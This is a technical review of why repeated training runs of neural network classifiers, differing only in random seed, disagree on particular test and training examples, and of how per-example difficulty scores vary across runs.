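# Disagreement between training runs on atypical and memorized examples

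## What it means for two training runs to disagree about an example

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are thousands to billions of numbers adjusted during training. The training algorithm starts with random weights, works through labeled examples in small batches, and after each batch changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on that batch. Several parts of this process are random, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two networks with different weights.

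Two training runs usually have similar overall accuracy, but they agree less closely on particular inputs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The networks got about 90% of the test pictures right, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point, but any two of them gave different labels to 10.7% of the test pictures on average.

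A common explanation for these differences is that the networks agree on typical examples and disagree on rare, ambiguous, mislabeled and memorized ones. This may be true for some of these four kinds of example and false for others, and whether it is true also depends on what "disagree" means.

### What a seed changes

A run is one complete training of a network, and a seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices. These include the starting weights, the order in which the examples arrive, the random flips and crops that developers apply to pictures to extend the dataset, and random operations inside the network such as dropout, which switches off some of its units at each step. Changing the seed does not change the training pictures, their labels, the architecture, or settings such as the learning rate.

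Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness, because the libraries that run networks on graphics processors often give up exact repeatability for speed. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, gave several runs the same starting weights and the same batches. Runs on an ordinary processor produced identical networks, but runs on a graphics processor produced networks that differed on 3.7% of test predictions, against about 8% for runs that shared neither weights nor batches. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the final networks varied nearly as much as if every random choice had changed.

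Simpler models lack this sensitivity because their training has one best solution, and every run ends at or near it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports that a linear model's accuracy varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across repeated training runs on CIFAR-10. Neural networks have many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and the seed in effect determines which one a run reaches.

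Papers use "seed" and "churn" in different ways, which can mislead a reader who compares them. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), the "canonical seed" decides which examples go into the training set and which into the test set, so a new seed changes the data as well. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses "churn" for the predictions that flip when a company retrains a model on updated data. Between runs that differ only in seed, churn and disagreement are the same quantity, the share of examples on which the two runs predict different labels.

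### The per-example error rate

A test picture's per-example error rate, written ε, is the fraction of runs that get it wrong when the same network is trained thousands of times. Jordan did 60,000 training runs of a small network on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Some pictures were classified correctly in many runs and incorrectly in many others. Test picture 776 was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, for an ε of 0.638, and picture 796 in 60.7%, for an ε of 0.393.

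Now take two runs with independent seeds. They differ in correctness on a picture if the first is right and the second wrong, which happens with probability (1−ε)ε, or if the first is wrong and the second right, which has the same probability. The total is

2ε(1−ε).

The result is about 0.04 for an easy picture with ε = 0.02, and 0.095 for a picture with ε = 0.95, which nearly every run misses. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 at ε = 0.5. Jordan's two pictures come out at 0.46 and 0.48. Correctness disagreement peaks at the borderline examples and is small at the hardest ones, because two runs that are both wrong count as agreeing. An example is seed-sensitive when its ε is well away from both 0 and 1.

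The formula requires only that the two seeds are independent. Errors on different pictures can be related in any way, and the expected correctness disagreement over a whole test set is still the average of 2ε(1−ε) over its pictures. With a limited number of runs, one can estimate the disagreement on a picture by counting pairs of runs. If k of B runs are wrong, the share of pairs that differ is 2k(B−k)/(B(B−1)), which approaches the formula as B grows. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) uses this pairwise share to measure how often a yes-or-no medical decision about one patient flips between retrainings. In the paper's simulated data, the flips were concentrated near the decision threshold and dropped toward zero on either side.

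With more than two classes, two runs can both be wrong and still predict different labels, so label disagreement can exceed correctness disagreement, though it can never be smaller. For a picture with ε = 0.95, two runs differ in correctness with probability 0.095. They differ in label with the same probability if all the wrong runs predict the same class, but with probability about 0.55 if the wrong runs split evenly between two classes. So runs agree on the labels of the hardest examples only when they make the same mistake. For *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur trained 250 networks on varying subsets of the data and recorded the majority prediction for each picture among the networks that had not trained on it. They found that run after run predicted the same wrong class for some pictures, while predictions for others were scattered.

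A network's accuracy does not determine how often two runs disagree. Suppose every run has a 10% error rate. If the runs all miss the same tenth of the pictures, they never differ in correctness. If instead each picture has an ε of 0.1, two runs differ in correctness on 18% of them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues make a similar point with two models of 90% and 91% accuracy, whose predictions could differ on 1% to 19% of examples. Jordan includes a proof that disagreement equals the error rate when runs are calibrated, meaning that a label predicted by a fraction q of runs is correct a fraction q of the time.

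### Atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled examples

An example can be hard for different reasons. An atypical example has the right label but looks unlike most others of its class, such as a running ostrich in a "bird" class made up mostly of perched finches. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) describes such examples as members of small subpopulations of a class. One example in the paper is a plate that looks much like the pictures in the "apple" class, which makes it both rare and easy to confuse with another class.

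An example is ambiguous when its content does not determine a single label. It may show too little detail, like a brown blur of 32 by 32 pixels that might be a cat or a dog. It may also show several objects that could each be the label, like a photograph of a desk labeled "mouse" that also shows a keyboard and a monitor.

A mislabeled example can be ordinary apart from its label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes two pictures of nevi, which are harmless moles. One is mislabeled "melanoma", and the other is correctly labeled but hard to learn. A network's predictions can stay uncertain on both pictures during training, so uncertainty alone does not distinguish a labeling mistake from a difficult case.

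Researchers categorize difficult examples differently. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) separates mislabeled examples from outliers and atypical ones, and notes that a labeling error changes the relation between input and label but not the inputs. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) uses the categories mislabeled, rare and complex, where complex examples need either a richer model or more data than the rest. That paper's mislabeled examples have labels flipped uniformly at random. Real mistakes are probably less random, since a doctor is more likely to confuse two similar lesions than to choose a diagnosis at random.

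The distinction matters because the kinds should have different values of ε on pictures outside the training set. An ambiguous picture plausibly has an ε near the middle, with different runs predicting different labels. An atypical picture could have almost any ε, depending on how many similar pictures the training set holds. A plain cat labeled "dog" should have an ε close to 1, since nearly every run will predict "cat" and count as wrong.

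*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives some evidence for that last expectation. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 classes, and all 66 got the same 1,892 pictures wrong. Human annotators had since relabeled the set. Excluding a few of the 1,892 on which the annotators were unsure, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a right label but showed several objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labeled object for which no classifier named a class present in the picture. The 66 classifiers are different models, and seeds of one model would presumably share even more of their mistakes. On this evidence, many of the examples that look extremely hard are mislabeled, and the runs agree on them.

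### Where two runs can differ

Two runs can differ over the same example in at least five places.

1. When they learn it. Baldock and colleagues count an example as learned at the training step after which the network's prediction for it no longer changes. One run may get there early and another late, and both may end with the same label.
2. The final label. This is what disagreement usually refers to, and 2ε(1−ε) gives its correct-or-wrong version.
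3. The confidence. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show ImageNet pictures that several runs label correctly with very different probabilities. Miller and Blume found much the same in risk estimates. With 500 training records held fixed and only the seed changing, simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50% received estimates that spread over 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network. In their data on heart attack patients, much of the spread lay among people at high risk, well above the treatment threshold, where it altered no decision.
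4. The prediction when the example is held out. An example is in-sample for a run that trained on it and held-out for a run that did not. Two runs that both trained without a certain ostrich can disagree about it even if any run that trained with it gets it right. The memorization score, the subject of a separate line of experiments, is the gap between a network's chance of getting an example right in-sample and its chance held-out.
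5. Predictions on similar new inputs. Having trained on that ostrich, two runs may both label it "bird" and still differ on the next ostrich.

### Why runs that fit every label cannot disagree on the training set

Modern networks are often large enough to interpolate, which means that they fit every training label. Two runs that interpolate predict the same label for every training example, because each predicts the label in the dataset. For the mislabeled cat, both predict "dog". On the training set, ε and disagreement are therefore both 0 for every example.

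Runs that interpolate the same training set assign the same final labels to it, including to the memorized examples. They can still differ in when they learned those examples, how confident they are, what they predict when the examples are held out, and how they classify similar new inputs. A claim that runs disagree on memorized examples therefore has to specify which of these differences it refers to.

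A network can fit an atypical training example and still misclassify similar examples outside the training set. Xu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, and reached close to 100% accuracy on its atypical training pictures, but only around 40% on the test pictures that depended most on them. They used adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed pictures and tends to lower test accuracy, so ordinary training may leave a narrower gap. Accuracy that low leaves a lot of room for runs to disagree on those test pictures, but it doesn't determine how often they do. Two runs would never differ in correctness if they missed the same 60% of the pictures, but would differ on 48% of them on average if each run had an independent 60% chance of error on every picture.

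The first remaining question is which examples runs disagree on (atypical, ambiguous, mislabeled or memorized) and in which of the five places they disagree. The second is how disagreement changes with capacity, the size of a network measured by its width, depth or number of parameters. Comparing final labels on the training set cannot answer the second question, because disagreement there is zero for any network large enough to fit every training label.

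Under the formula, a larger network can either raise or lower disagreement on new inputs. If it lowers ε on one picture from 0.5 to 0.02, disagreement on that picture drops from 0.5 to about 0.04. If the same increase in size lowers ε on another picture from 0.95 to 0.5, disagreement there rises from 0.095 to 0.5, even though the larger network is better on both pictures. Whether the disputed set grows or shrinks with network size depends on how many pictures of each sort a dataset contains, and counting them requires repeated runs at several sizes.

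## Training the same network many times on the same data

Training repeatedly on the same data with different seeds gives a direct estimate of each example's error rate ε. If all examples were equally hard, every ε would be close to the average error rate, and two runs could disagree on any example. If most values are near 0 or 1 instead, two runs will disagree mainly on the examples in between.

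In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer network 100 times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a new random initialization and data order each time. They stopped each run after one epoch (one pass through the training set) and computed how often the 100 runs misclassified each of 1,000 examples. Many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run, and others were misclassified in nearly every run.

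Chance alone would make some examples wrong in more runs than others, so Arpit and colleagues compared the number of runs that misclassified each example with a baseline in which every example has the same probability of error. With 100 runs and an error rate of 10%, each example would be wrong in about 10 runs, give or take 3. The counts for real digits varied much more than that, while the counts for inputs of pure random noise matched the baseline closely. Different runs therefore tend to get the same digits right and the same digits wrong, at least after one epoch. This is weak evidence about finished networks, because every run may get a digit right after twenty epochs even if every run missed it after one.

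### Runs learn examples in a similar order

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. After each epoch they recorded the share of networks that classified each image correctly, which is 1−ε at that point in training. Before training, the shares clustered around the rate of a random guess. Within a few epochs they split into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1, and as accuracy improved, images moved from the lower group to the upper one. Most images went quickly from being misclassified by every network to being classified correctly by every network.

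The same thing happened on training and held-out images, and with 100 text classifiers that sorted programming questions by language. Hacohen and colleagues also trained 20 networks on CIFAR-100 and recorded the epoch after which each network always classified a given image correctly. That epoch varied relatively little between networks. Runs can differ in when they learn an example, but these differences seem small compared with the differences between examples.

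The shared order seems to depend on both the neural networks and the structure of natural data. Two of the paper's controls count against the explanation that any learning method would learn typical examples first and unusual ones later. AdaBoost, which combines many simple linear classifiers, learned the same data in an order that had little in common with the networks' order. On some artificial image datasets, networks of a single architecture learned the task successfully but learned the examples in different orders depending on the seed. The shared order does not depend much on the particular training examples, because networks trained on separate random portions of a dataset still learned a common test set in almost the same order.

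Averages over networks can hide partial agreement, so Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, used a stricter measure. They trained five networks, and after each epoch they divided the number of training images that all five got right by the number that at least one got right. The lowest possible ratio depends on accuracy. Five networks with 80% accuracy could each miss a different fifth of the images, leaving none that all five get right. At 90% accuracy, their errors can cover at most half the images, so all five must be right on at least the other half. If five networks with 90% accuracy made errors independently, they would all be right on about 59% of the images (0.9⁵).

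On CIFAR-10, the measured agreement was clearly higher than both the minimum and the value for independent networks, and the gap over the minimum was widest in the early epochs. The results were similar when the networks had different architectures, from the small LeNet5 to the 121-layer DenseNet121. Agreement also correlated with simple properties of the images, such as the number of distinct segments and the strength of the edges. Pliushch and colleagues take this as evidence that the learning order comes from the images, though a correlation with edge strength doesn't show that edges make an image hard.

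In these experiments, the training images show little beyond when learning happens. As training accuracy approaches 100%, the minimum possible agreement between runs does too, so agreement can no longer distinguish runs that learn alike from runs that don't.

### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Finished networks show the same split on images outside the training set. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 13 variants of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They changed one thing at a time, either something a seed would change, such as the starting weights or data order, or something beyond that, such as the optimizer, batch size, architecture or sample of training images. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. On the other 37.5%, at least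 one network was right and at least one was wrong.

The average accuracy was 69%. If all images had been equally hard and the networks independent, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the images, and there would have been practically no image that all 13 missed.

The paper uses a statistic called error consistency to measure how much two networks' errors overlap. It is 0 when the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 when both networks make errors on exactly the same images. It was around 0.7 for nearly every change. By chance, two networks with 69% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on about 57% of images. A consistency of 0.7 raises this to about 87%, so the two networks differ in correctness on roughly 13% of images. For comparison, Summers and Dinneen found that ResNet-18 runs with 71.9% accuracy gave different labels to 20.7% of the same validation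 images. Disagreement in labels is expected to be higher than disagreement in correctness.

Changing the architecture affected error consistency about as much as allowing the small rounding differences of a graphics processor. The 13 networks are therefore more informative about seeds than their design suggests, because changing only the seed probably changes the errors about as much as the other changes did.

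Thirteen networks are too few to show that runs never disagree on an image. An image with a 5% chance of being misclassified in each run (ε = 0.05) has about an even chance of being classified correctly in all 13 independent runs, so some of the 48.2% of images that every network got right would show an occasional error in a longer series. A comparison of 11 very different models, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and text together, and a network that sees only small patches of the image, gave similar figures with a looser criterion. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

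Meding and colleagues then removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong, and measured error consistency on the rest. It fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs of models. They argue that the easy and impossible images had been hiding real differences between models. But the selection itself causes part of the fall. With only two networks, it would leave only images that one network got right and the other got wrong. With 11 or 13 networks the effect is much weaker, but it still lowers consistency.

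It's less clear what the impossible images are. Meding and colleagues used software to find likely label errors and concluded that these have only a minor influence on the number of images that every network misses. Guo found that most of the 1,892 images that all 66 of his classifiers missed were mislabeled. The different sizes of the two sets make these results easier to reconcile. The 14.3% in the ResNet-18 experiment is about 7,150 images, nearly four times as many as in Guo's set. Many of the extra images probably have correct labels but are too hard for a network with 69% accuracy. The studies also found label errors in different ways. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation images are mislabeled, while the human annotators in Guo's study put it at 11.1%.

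Meding and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of images, one that every network got right and one that every network got wrong. The volunteers picked the easier image 81% of the time, so whatever makes these images hard for networks is at least partly visible to people.

### Counting the pictures on which two runs differ

With only a handful of runs, one can sort images into those the network always classifies correctly, those it always gets wrong and those in between. Jordan trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 enough times to estimate ε precisely for every test image. The experiment included 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs), which gave 240,000 sets of test predictions. At 64 epochs, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points.

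After 64 epochs of training, a lucky seed does better on particular pictures but has almost no general advantage. Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. They did after 4 epochs, but after 64 epochs the relation had almost vanished, and the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other.

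Jordan then tested whether errors on different pictures are independent, meaning that a run that gets one picture wrong is no more or less likely to get another wrong. Pictures 776 and 796 were classified correctly in 36.2% and 60.7% of runs. If the errors were independent, the same run would get both right 21.97% of the time, the product of the two shares. Runs actually got both right 21.83% of the time, a difference small enough to come from chance. Out of nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

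If errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the number of errors from run to run is the sum of ε(1−ε) over all pictures, where ε is the probability of error on each picture. From the measured values of ε, Jordan predicted a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, close to the observed 0.149. The prediction fails for short training. After 4 epochs, the predicted value is 0.22 points and the observed value is 0.56, because at that stage some runs are better overall than others.

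The predicted deviation of 0.145 points and the mean accuracy of 94.42%, both from the 64-epoch setting, can also be used to calculate how many errors two runs share. The paper does not include this calculation, so the figures that follow are derived from its published numbers.

- A deviation of 0.145% on 10,000 pictures is 14.5 pictures. Its square, about 210, is the sum of ε(1−ε).
- An accuracy of 94.42% means 558 errors per run on average, which is the sum of ε.
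- Both of two runs miss a picture with probability ε². The sum of ε² is 558 − 210, so two runs share about 348 errors.
- Each run also makes about 210 errors that the other does not. The two runs therefore differ in correctness on about 420 pictures, or 4.2% of the test set.

These figures hold even if errors on different pictures are related, since Jordan computed the 0.145% from the values of ε themselves.

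About 62% of the pictures that one run gets wrong are also wrong in the next. If all 10,000 pictures had been equally hard, two runs would have shared only about 31 errors and differed on about 1,050 pictures. If each picture's error probability ε had been either 0 or 1, they would have shared all 558 errors and differed on none.

The same sum limits how many pictures can be seed-sensitive. Each picture contributes at most 0.25 to the total of 210, so at least 840 pictures must have an ε other than 0 or 1. The 420 pictures on which one pair of runs differs come from this larger pool, and another pair will differ on a partly different 420. A picture with an ε between 0.1 and 0.9 contributes at least 0.09, so there can be at most about 2,300 such pictures. The remaining pictures, more than three quarters of the test set, are each right in at least 90% of runs or wrong in at least 90%.

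Bhojanapalli and colleagues independently measured label disagreement between pairs of runs on five datasets, with 10 runs per dataset, and reported it separately for pictures that a run classified correctly and those it misclassified. On CIFAR-10, with a 56-layer network, a second run gave a different, and therefore wrong, label to 2.62% of the pictures that the first run got right. The first run's accuracy was 93.97%, so these are 2.46% of all pictures, which is the average of ε(1−ε). Exactly one of the two runs is right on twice that share, or 4.9% of pictures, and a second run repeats about 59% of the first run's errors. Both figures are close to those from Jordan's runs, although the network is different. The table applies the same arithmetic to all five datasets.

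| Dataset | Accuracy | Label disagreement | Correctness disagreement (arithmetic) | Errors of one run on which a second run is also wrong (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 59% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 14.3% | 10.3% | 60% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 16.7% | 69% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 85% |

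Training runs disagree much more often on pictures that networks find hard. Across the five datasets, a second run changed the label on 3% to 11% of the pictures that the first run got right, and on 45% to 70% of those it got wrong. When two CIFAR-10 runs both misclassify a picture, they give it the same wrong label nearly four times out of five, but CIFAR-100 runs do so less than half the time. Many of the pictures that CIFAR-100 networks consistently misclassify therefore get different wrong labels from different runs.

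Accuracy and disagreement between runs are only loosely connected. The networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 have similar accuracy, but correctness disagreement is about half as large on ImageNet. The networks differ as well as the datasets, so this gap may not be due to the data alone.

In a better-controlled comparison, Jordan lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 87.5% either by removing the random flips and crops from training or by removing 80% of the training data. Accuracy varied 3.5 times as much between runs without flips and crops as between runs with less data. Averaging the predictions of many runs raised accuracy to 91.2% without flips and crops and to 89.8% with less data. Averaging corrects errors that other runs don't share, so the runs without flips and crops probably had fewer errors in common.

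### Why test pictures reveal little about memorized examples

Jordan, Bhojanapalli, Summers, Meding and their colleagues all measured disagreement rates on pictures that no run trained on. These rates support the claim that runs differ on hard or borderline pictures, but they don't bear directly on the claim that runs differ on memorized ones, because a network cannot have memorized a picture outside its training data.

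Runs that interpolate the training set agree on the label of every training picture, so comparing their labels on those pictures would reveal no disagreement. Measuring how including an example in the training set changes a network's behavior on it requires runs on different training sets, and most of these experiments used the same one for every run. Hacohen and colleagues and Meding and colleagues did train some networks on separate portions of the data, but they did not measure the effect of leaving out a particular example. Without such comparisons, the experiments cannot establish whether two runs differ on a test picture because the training set held only one or two similar pictures or for another reason, such as blur in the test picture.

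These experiments also count the images on which networks disagree without classifying them as atypical or ambiguous. Meding and colleagues looked for label errors, but they did so among the images that all networks missed. The sum of ε(1−ε) would be the same whether the images that networks disagree on were all atypical, such as rare dog breeds, or all ambiguous, such as brown smudges.

### Which random choice makes runs differ

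A seed fixes several random choices at once, and one of them could cause most of the disagreement. Summers and Dinneen tested this by giving each source of randomness its own seed. They varied the starting weights, the data order, the random flips and crops, and the graphics processor's rounding one at a time and in three combinations, with 100 runs for each setting. Average disagreement between runs was between 10.5% and 10.7% in every case, and varying everything together produced no more disagreement than varying one thing.

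One explanation for the disagreement between runs is that training amplifies any difference, however small. In one demonstration, researchers changed a single weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313 and kept everything else identical. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. Over 100 such runs, each with a different weight changed, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test pictures.

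The same tiny change caused about as much disagreement as varying all sources of randomness in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 (4.7% against 4.8%), in ResNet-18 on ImageNet (20.6% against 20.7%) and in a small language model that predicts the next word (17.7% against 17.4%). On MNIST it caused only about half as much (0.30% against 0.56%). It did not change any of a linear model's test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made the model unstable. The instability also does not depend on the first steps of training. Networks that trained identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then received different random choices varied nearly as much in accuracy as networks that differed from the start.

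Bhojanapalli and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving every CIFAR-10 run on a CPU the same starting weights reduced disagreement from 8.0% to 5.7%, while giving every run the same batches hardly changed it. Jordan's replication of Summers and Dinneen suggests that training length partly explains such conflicts. With 4 epochs of training, varying only the starting weights gave 26% less variance in accuracy than varying every source of randomness. From 32 epochs on, varying any one source gave as much variance as varying them all. The effect of multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 also depended on training length. In short training, pairs that differed only by this change disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively.

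Training length is probably not the whole explanation. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different scales. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest, even though every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels. Training for 5,000 epochs left this gap essentially unchanged. With a standard, well-tuned recipe that used a higher learning rate and penalized large weights, the gap disappeared and accuracy was 94.2%.

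Runs with different seeds normally share the same scale of weights, so Das and colleagues did not measure disagreement between seeds. They report the mean and spread of accuracy over 10 seeds, without results for individual pictures. Their result still makes it plausible that the training recipe determines how much of the starting weights survives in the finished network. This would explain why some laboratories find that starting weights matter more than data order, while others find that all sources of randomness matter equally.

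Different sources of randomness can cause equal amounts of disagreement without causing it on the same pictures. Results from averaging give some reason to think that the set of disputed pictures is fairly stable. Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of several runs and compared one such average with another. Disagreement fell from 10.7% between single runs to 6.9% between averages of two runs, 4.1% between averages of five and 2.0% between averages of twenty. Most pictures thus have a preferred label, to which averages of different runs converge, and an individual run departs from it on a minority of pictures.

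### Inputs unlike the training data

Jordan's finding that no seed is better than another holds for test pictures that resemble the training data, but on three sets of unusual pictures, some runs were better than others. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varies, meaning the accuracy they would have on an unlimited supply of pictures of a given kind. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on pictures like those in the ImageNet validation set, 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same classes, and about 0.18 points on the other two sets.

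Hacohen and colleagues gave their 27 ResNet-50 networks several kinds of input, including ImageNet test images, photographs of indoor scenes from another dataset, computer-generated images and random noise. The networks agreed more on the labels of image sets that were more natural and more similar to the training data. Even on random noise, they agreed more than they would have by chance.

Both results fit the idea that runs differ most on atypical inputs, but they compare whole datasets, and a rare ostrich in an ordinary test set is less atypical than a pencil sketch. Runs that do better on some unusual inputs also tend to do better on others of the same kind. In Jordan's data, networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R, which also has many sketch-like pictures, but no better on ObjectNet, which does not. A run that happens to classify one ordinary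 test picture correctly is almost never more likely than other runs to get another right, whereas success on one sketch seems to make success on other sketches somewhat more likely.

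## Scores of example difficulty and how much they change from run to run

Estimating ε directly takes many complete runs, and the estimate is uninformative on the training set once the networks interpolate. Difficulty scores, which rank examples by how hard they are for a network to learn, need fewer runs. They also work on training examples, because most are computed from what happens to an example while a network is still learning it. Researchers mostly use these scores to find labeling mistakes or to remove training examples that a network doesn't need. If examples get similar ranks in every run, difficulty is mainly a property of the data. If the ranks change with the seed, a score from a single run is an unreliable measure of any individual example's difficulty.

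### How four common scores work

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, scored each example by its number of forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they checked an example only when it came up in a batch, and the count can miss some events. They call an example that the network learns and never forgets "unforgettable", and they rank examples that it never learns as the hardest.

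Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, used logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The margin at epoch t is the logit of the assigned label y minus the largest other logit:

M(t) = z_y(t) − max z_i(t), over all classes i other than y.

The area under the margin is the average of M(t) over the epochs. It tends to be low or negative for mislabeled examples. If a picture of a bird is labeled "dog", the updates from that picture raise its "dog" logit, but the updates from correctly labeled birds raise its "bird" logit, which stays higher for most of training.

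In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) measured how far a network's predicted probabilities p are from the label y after a few epochs. The label y is a list with 1 for the assigned class and 0 for every other class. Their measure was the error norm, ‖p − y‖₂, which is the length of the difference, averaged over 10 runs. If a network gives a picture 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for deer, the error norm is 0.37 when the label is "cat" and 1.07 when it is "dog".

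The error norm approximates the gradient norm, a score that takes more computation and measures the size of the weight change an example would produce. The 2021 version of the paper also claimed that gradient norms from untrained networks could identify the important examples. In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected it. The results for the error norm a few epochs into training remain valid.

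Baldock and colleagues computed prediction depth from the trained network. For each picture, they found the 30 training examples with the closest internal representations after each layer and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where this label matches the network's final prediction there and at every later layer. A typical picture may have a depth of 0, meaning that its nearest neighbors in raw pixels already give the final prediction. Pictures whose prediction settles only in the last layer tend to be mislabeled or visually confusing.

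### High scores mix several kinds of example

These scores do not by themselves distinguish atypical examples from ambiguous or mislabeled ones. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most forgotten examples were mislabeled, and no mislabeled example was unforgettable. In unaltered CIFAR-10, the most forgotten pictures had unusual features, such as a truck on a brown background. In CIFAR-100, each of the 36 most forgotten pictures appears in the training set more than once, under different labels. One picture is labeled "girl" in one place and "baby" in another, so a network can classify both copies correctly only by telling them apart by their random crops.

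Paul and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring examples were useful by training networks on 40% of CIFAR-10. They ranked the examples by error norm, trained on a consecutive band, and moved the band toward harder examples. Accuracy rose until the band included the hardest ones. The best band left out about 500 of them, and it left out more after they randomized 10% of the labels. High-scoring examples therefore include both valuable atypical pictures and harmful mislabeled ones.

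Pleiss and colleagues tried to separate mislabeled examples from hard ones by moving a random sample of the training pictures into a made-up extra class, so that the network could fit those labels only by memorizing them. They then flagged every other example whose area under the margin was no higher than the sample's 99th percentile. On the standard CIFAR-100 training set the method flagged 13% of the pictures, and removing them cut test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. The method works less well when the mistakes are systematic. If 40% of all birds carry the label "dog", the network partly learns that birds are dogs, which raises the margins of the mislabeled birds, and the method misses many of them.

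### Runs rank examples in a similar order

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10 with 10 seeds. The average correlation between the counts from two seeds was 89.2%. When they split the seeds into two groups of five and summed the counts in each group, the correlation between the groups was 97.6%. This is the correlation to expect if every example has a fixed tendency to be forgotten and each run adds independent noise. In that case, a correlation of 0.892 means that noise makes up 10.8% of the variance in one run's counts. Averaging five runs divides the noise variance by five, so the expected correlation is 0.892/(0.892 + 0.0216), or 0.976.

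Toneva and colleagues found that about 31% of CIFAR-10 training images were unforgettable in all five seeds they compared, against 92% for MNIST. In a control experiment, they applied randomly shuffled updates to a copy of the network, which caused at most two forgetting events per example. The long tail of frequently forgotten examples is therefore unlikely to result from random updates.

The ranking also stays similar under many changes other than the seed. Pleiss and colleagues found a rank correlation of 98% between the area-under-the-margin rankings of networks with different depths and architectures. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), 142 combinations of architecture and training procedure learned CIFAR-10 images in a broadly similar order, although fully connected networks differed noticeably from convolutional ones. Wu and colleagues also compared six difficulty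 measures and found high rank correlations among them. The one notable exception was the loss of ResNet-18 after 180 epochs, which no longer correlated with the other measures. They suspect that the network had memorized the training set by then, so its loss was close to zero on every image.

Baldock and colleagues compared prediction depths across seeds and architectures on four datasets and described them as highly consistent. The depths matched more closely between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional and a fully connected network.

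### Forty runs of one network

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, asked how reliable such scores are for individual examples. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed eight scores for every training example in each run. These included the area under the margin, the number of forgetting events, the gradient and error norms at epoch 20, and the average loss over training. They also used two scores that other researchers had computed from groups of networks.

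For most scores, easy examples had nearly the same value in every run, while harder examples varied more between runs and differed more from one another. An example's rank changes when its score varies between runs by more than the gap to neighboring examples. The scores of easy examples vary little, but they are so close together that a tiny change can move one example past many others. As a result, for every score, most examples had no consistent rank, whether they were easy or hard.

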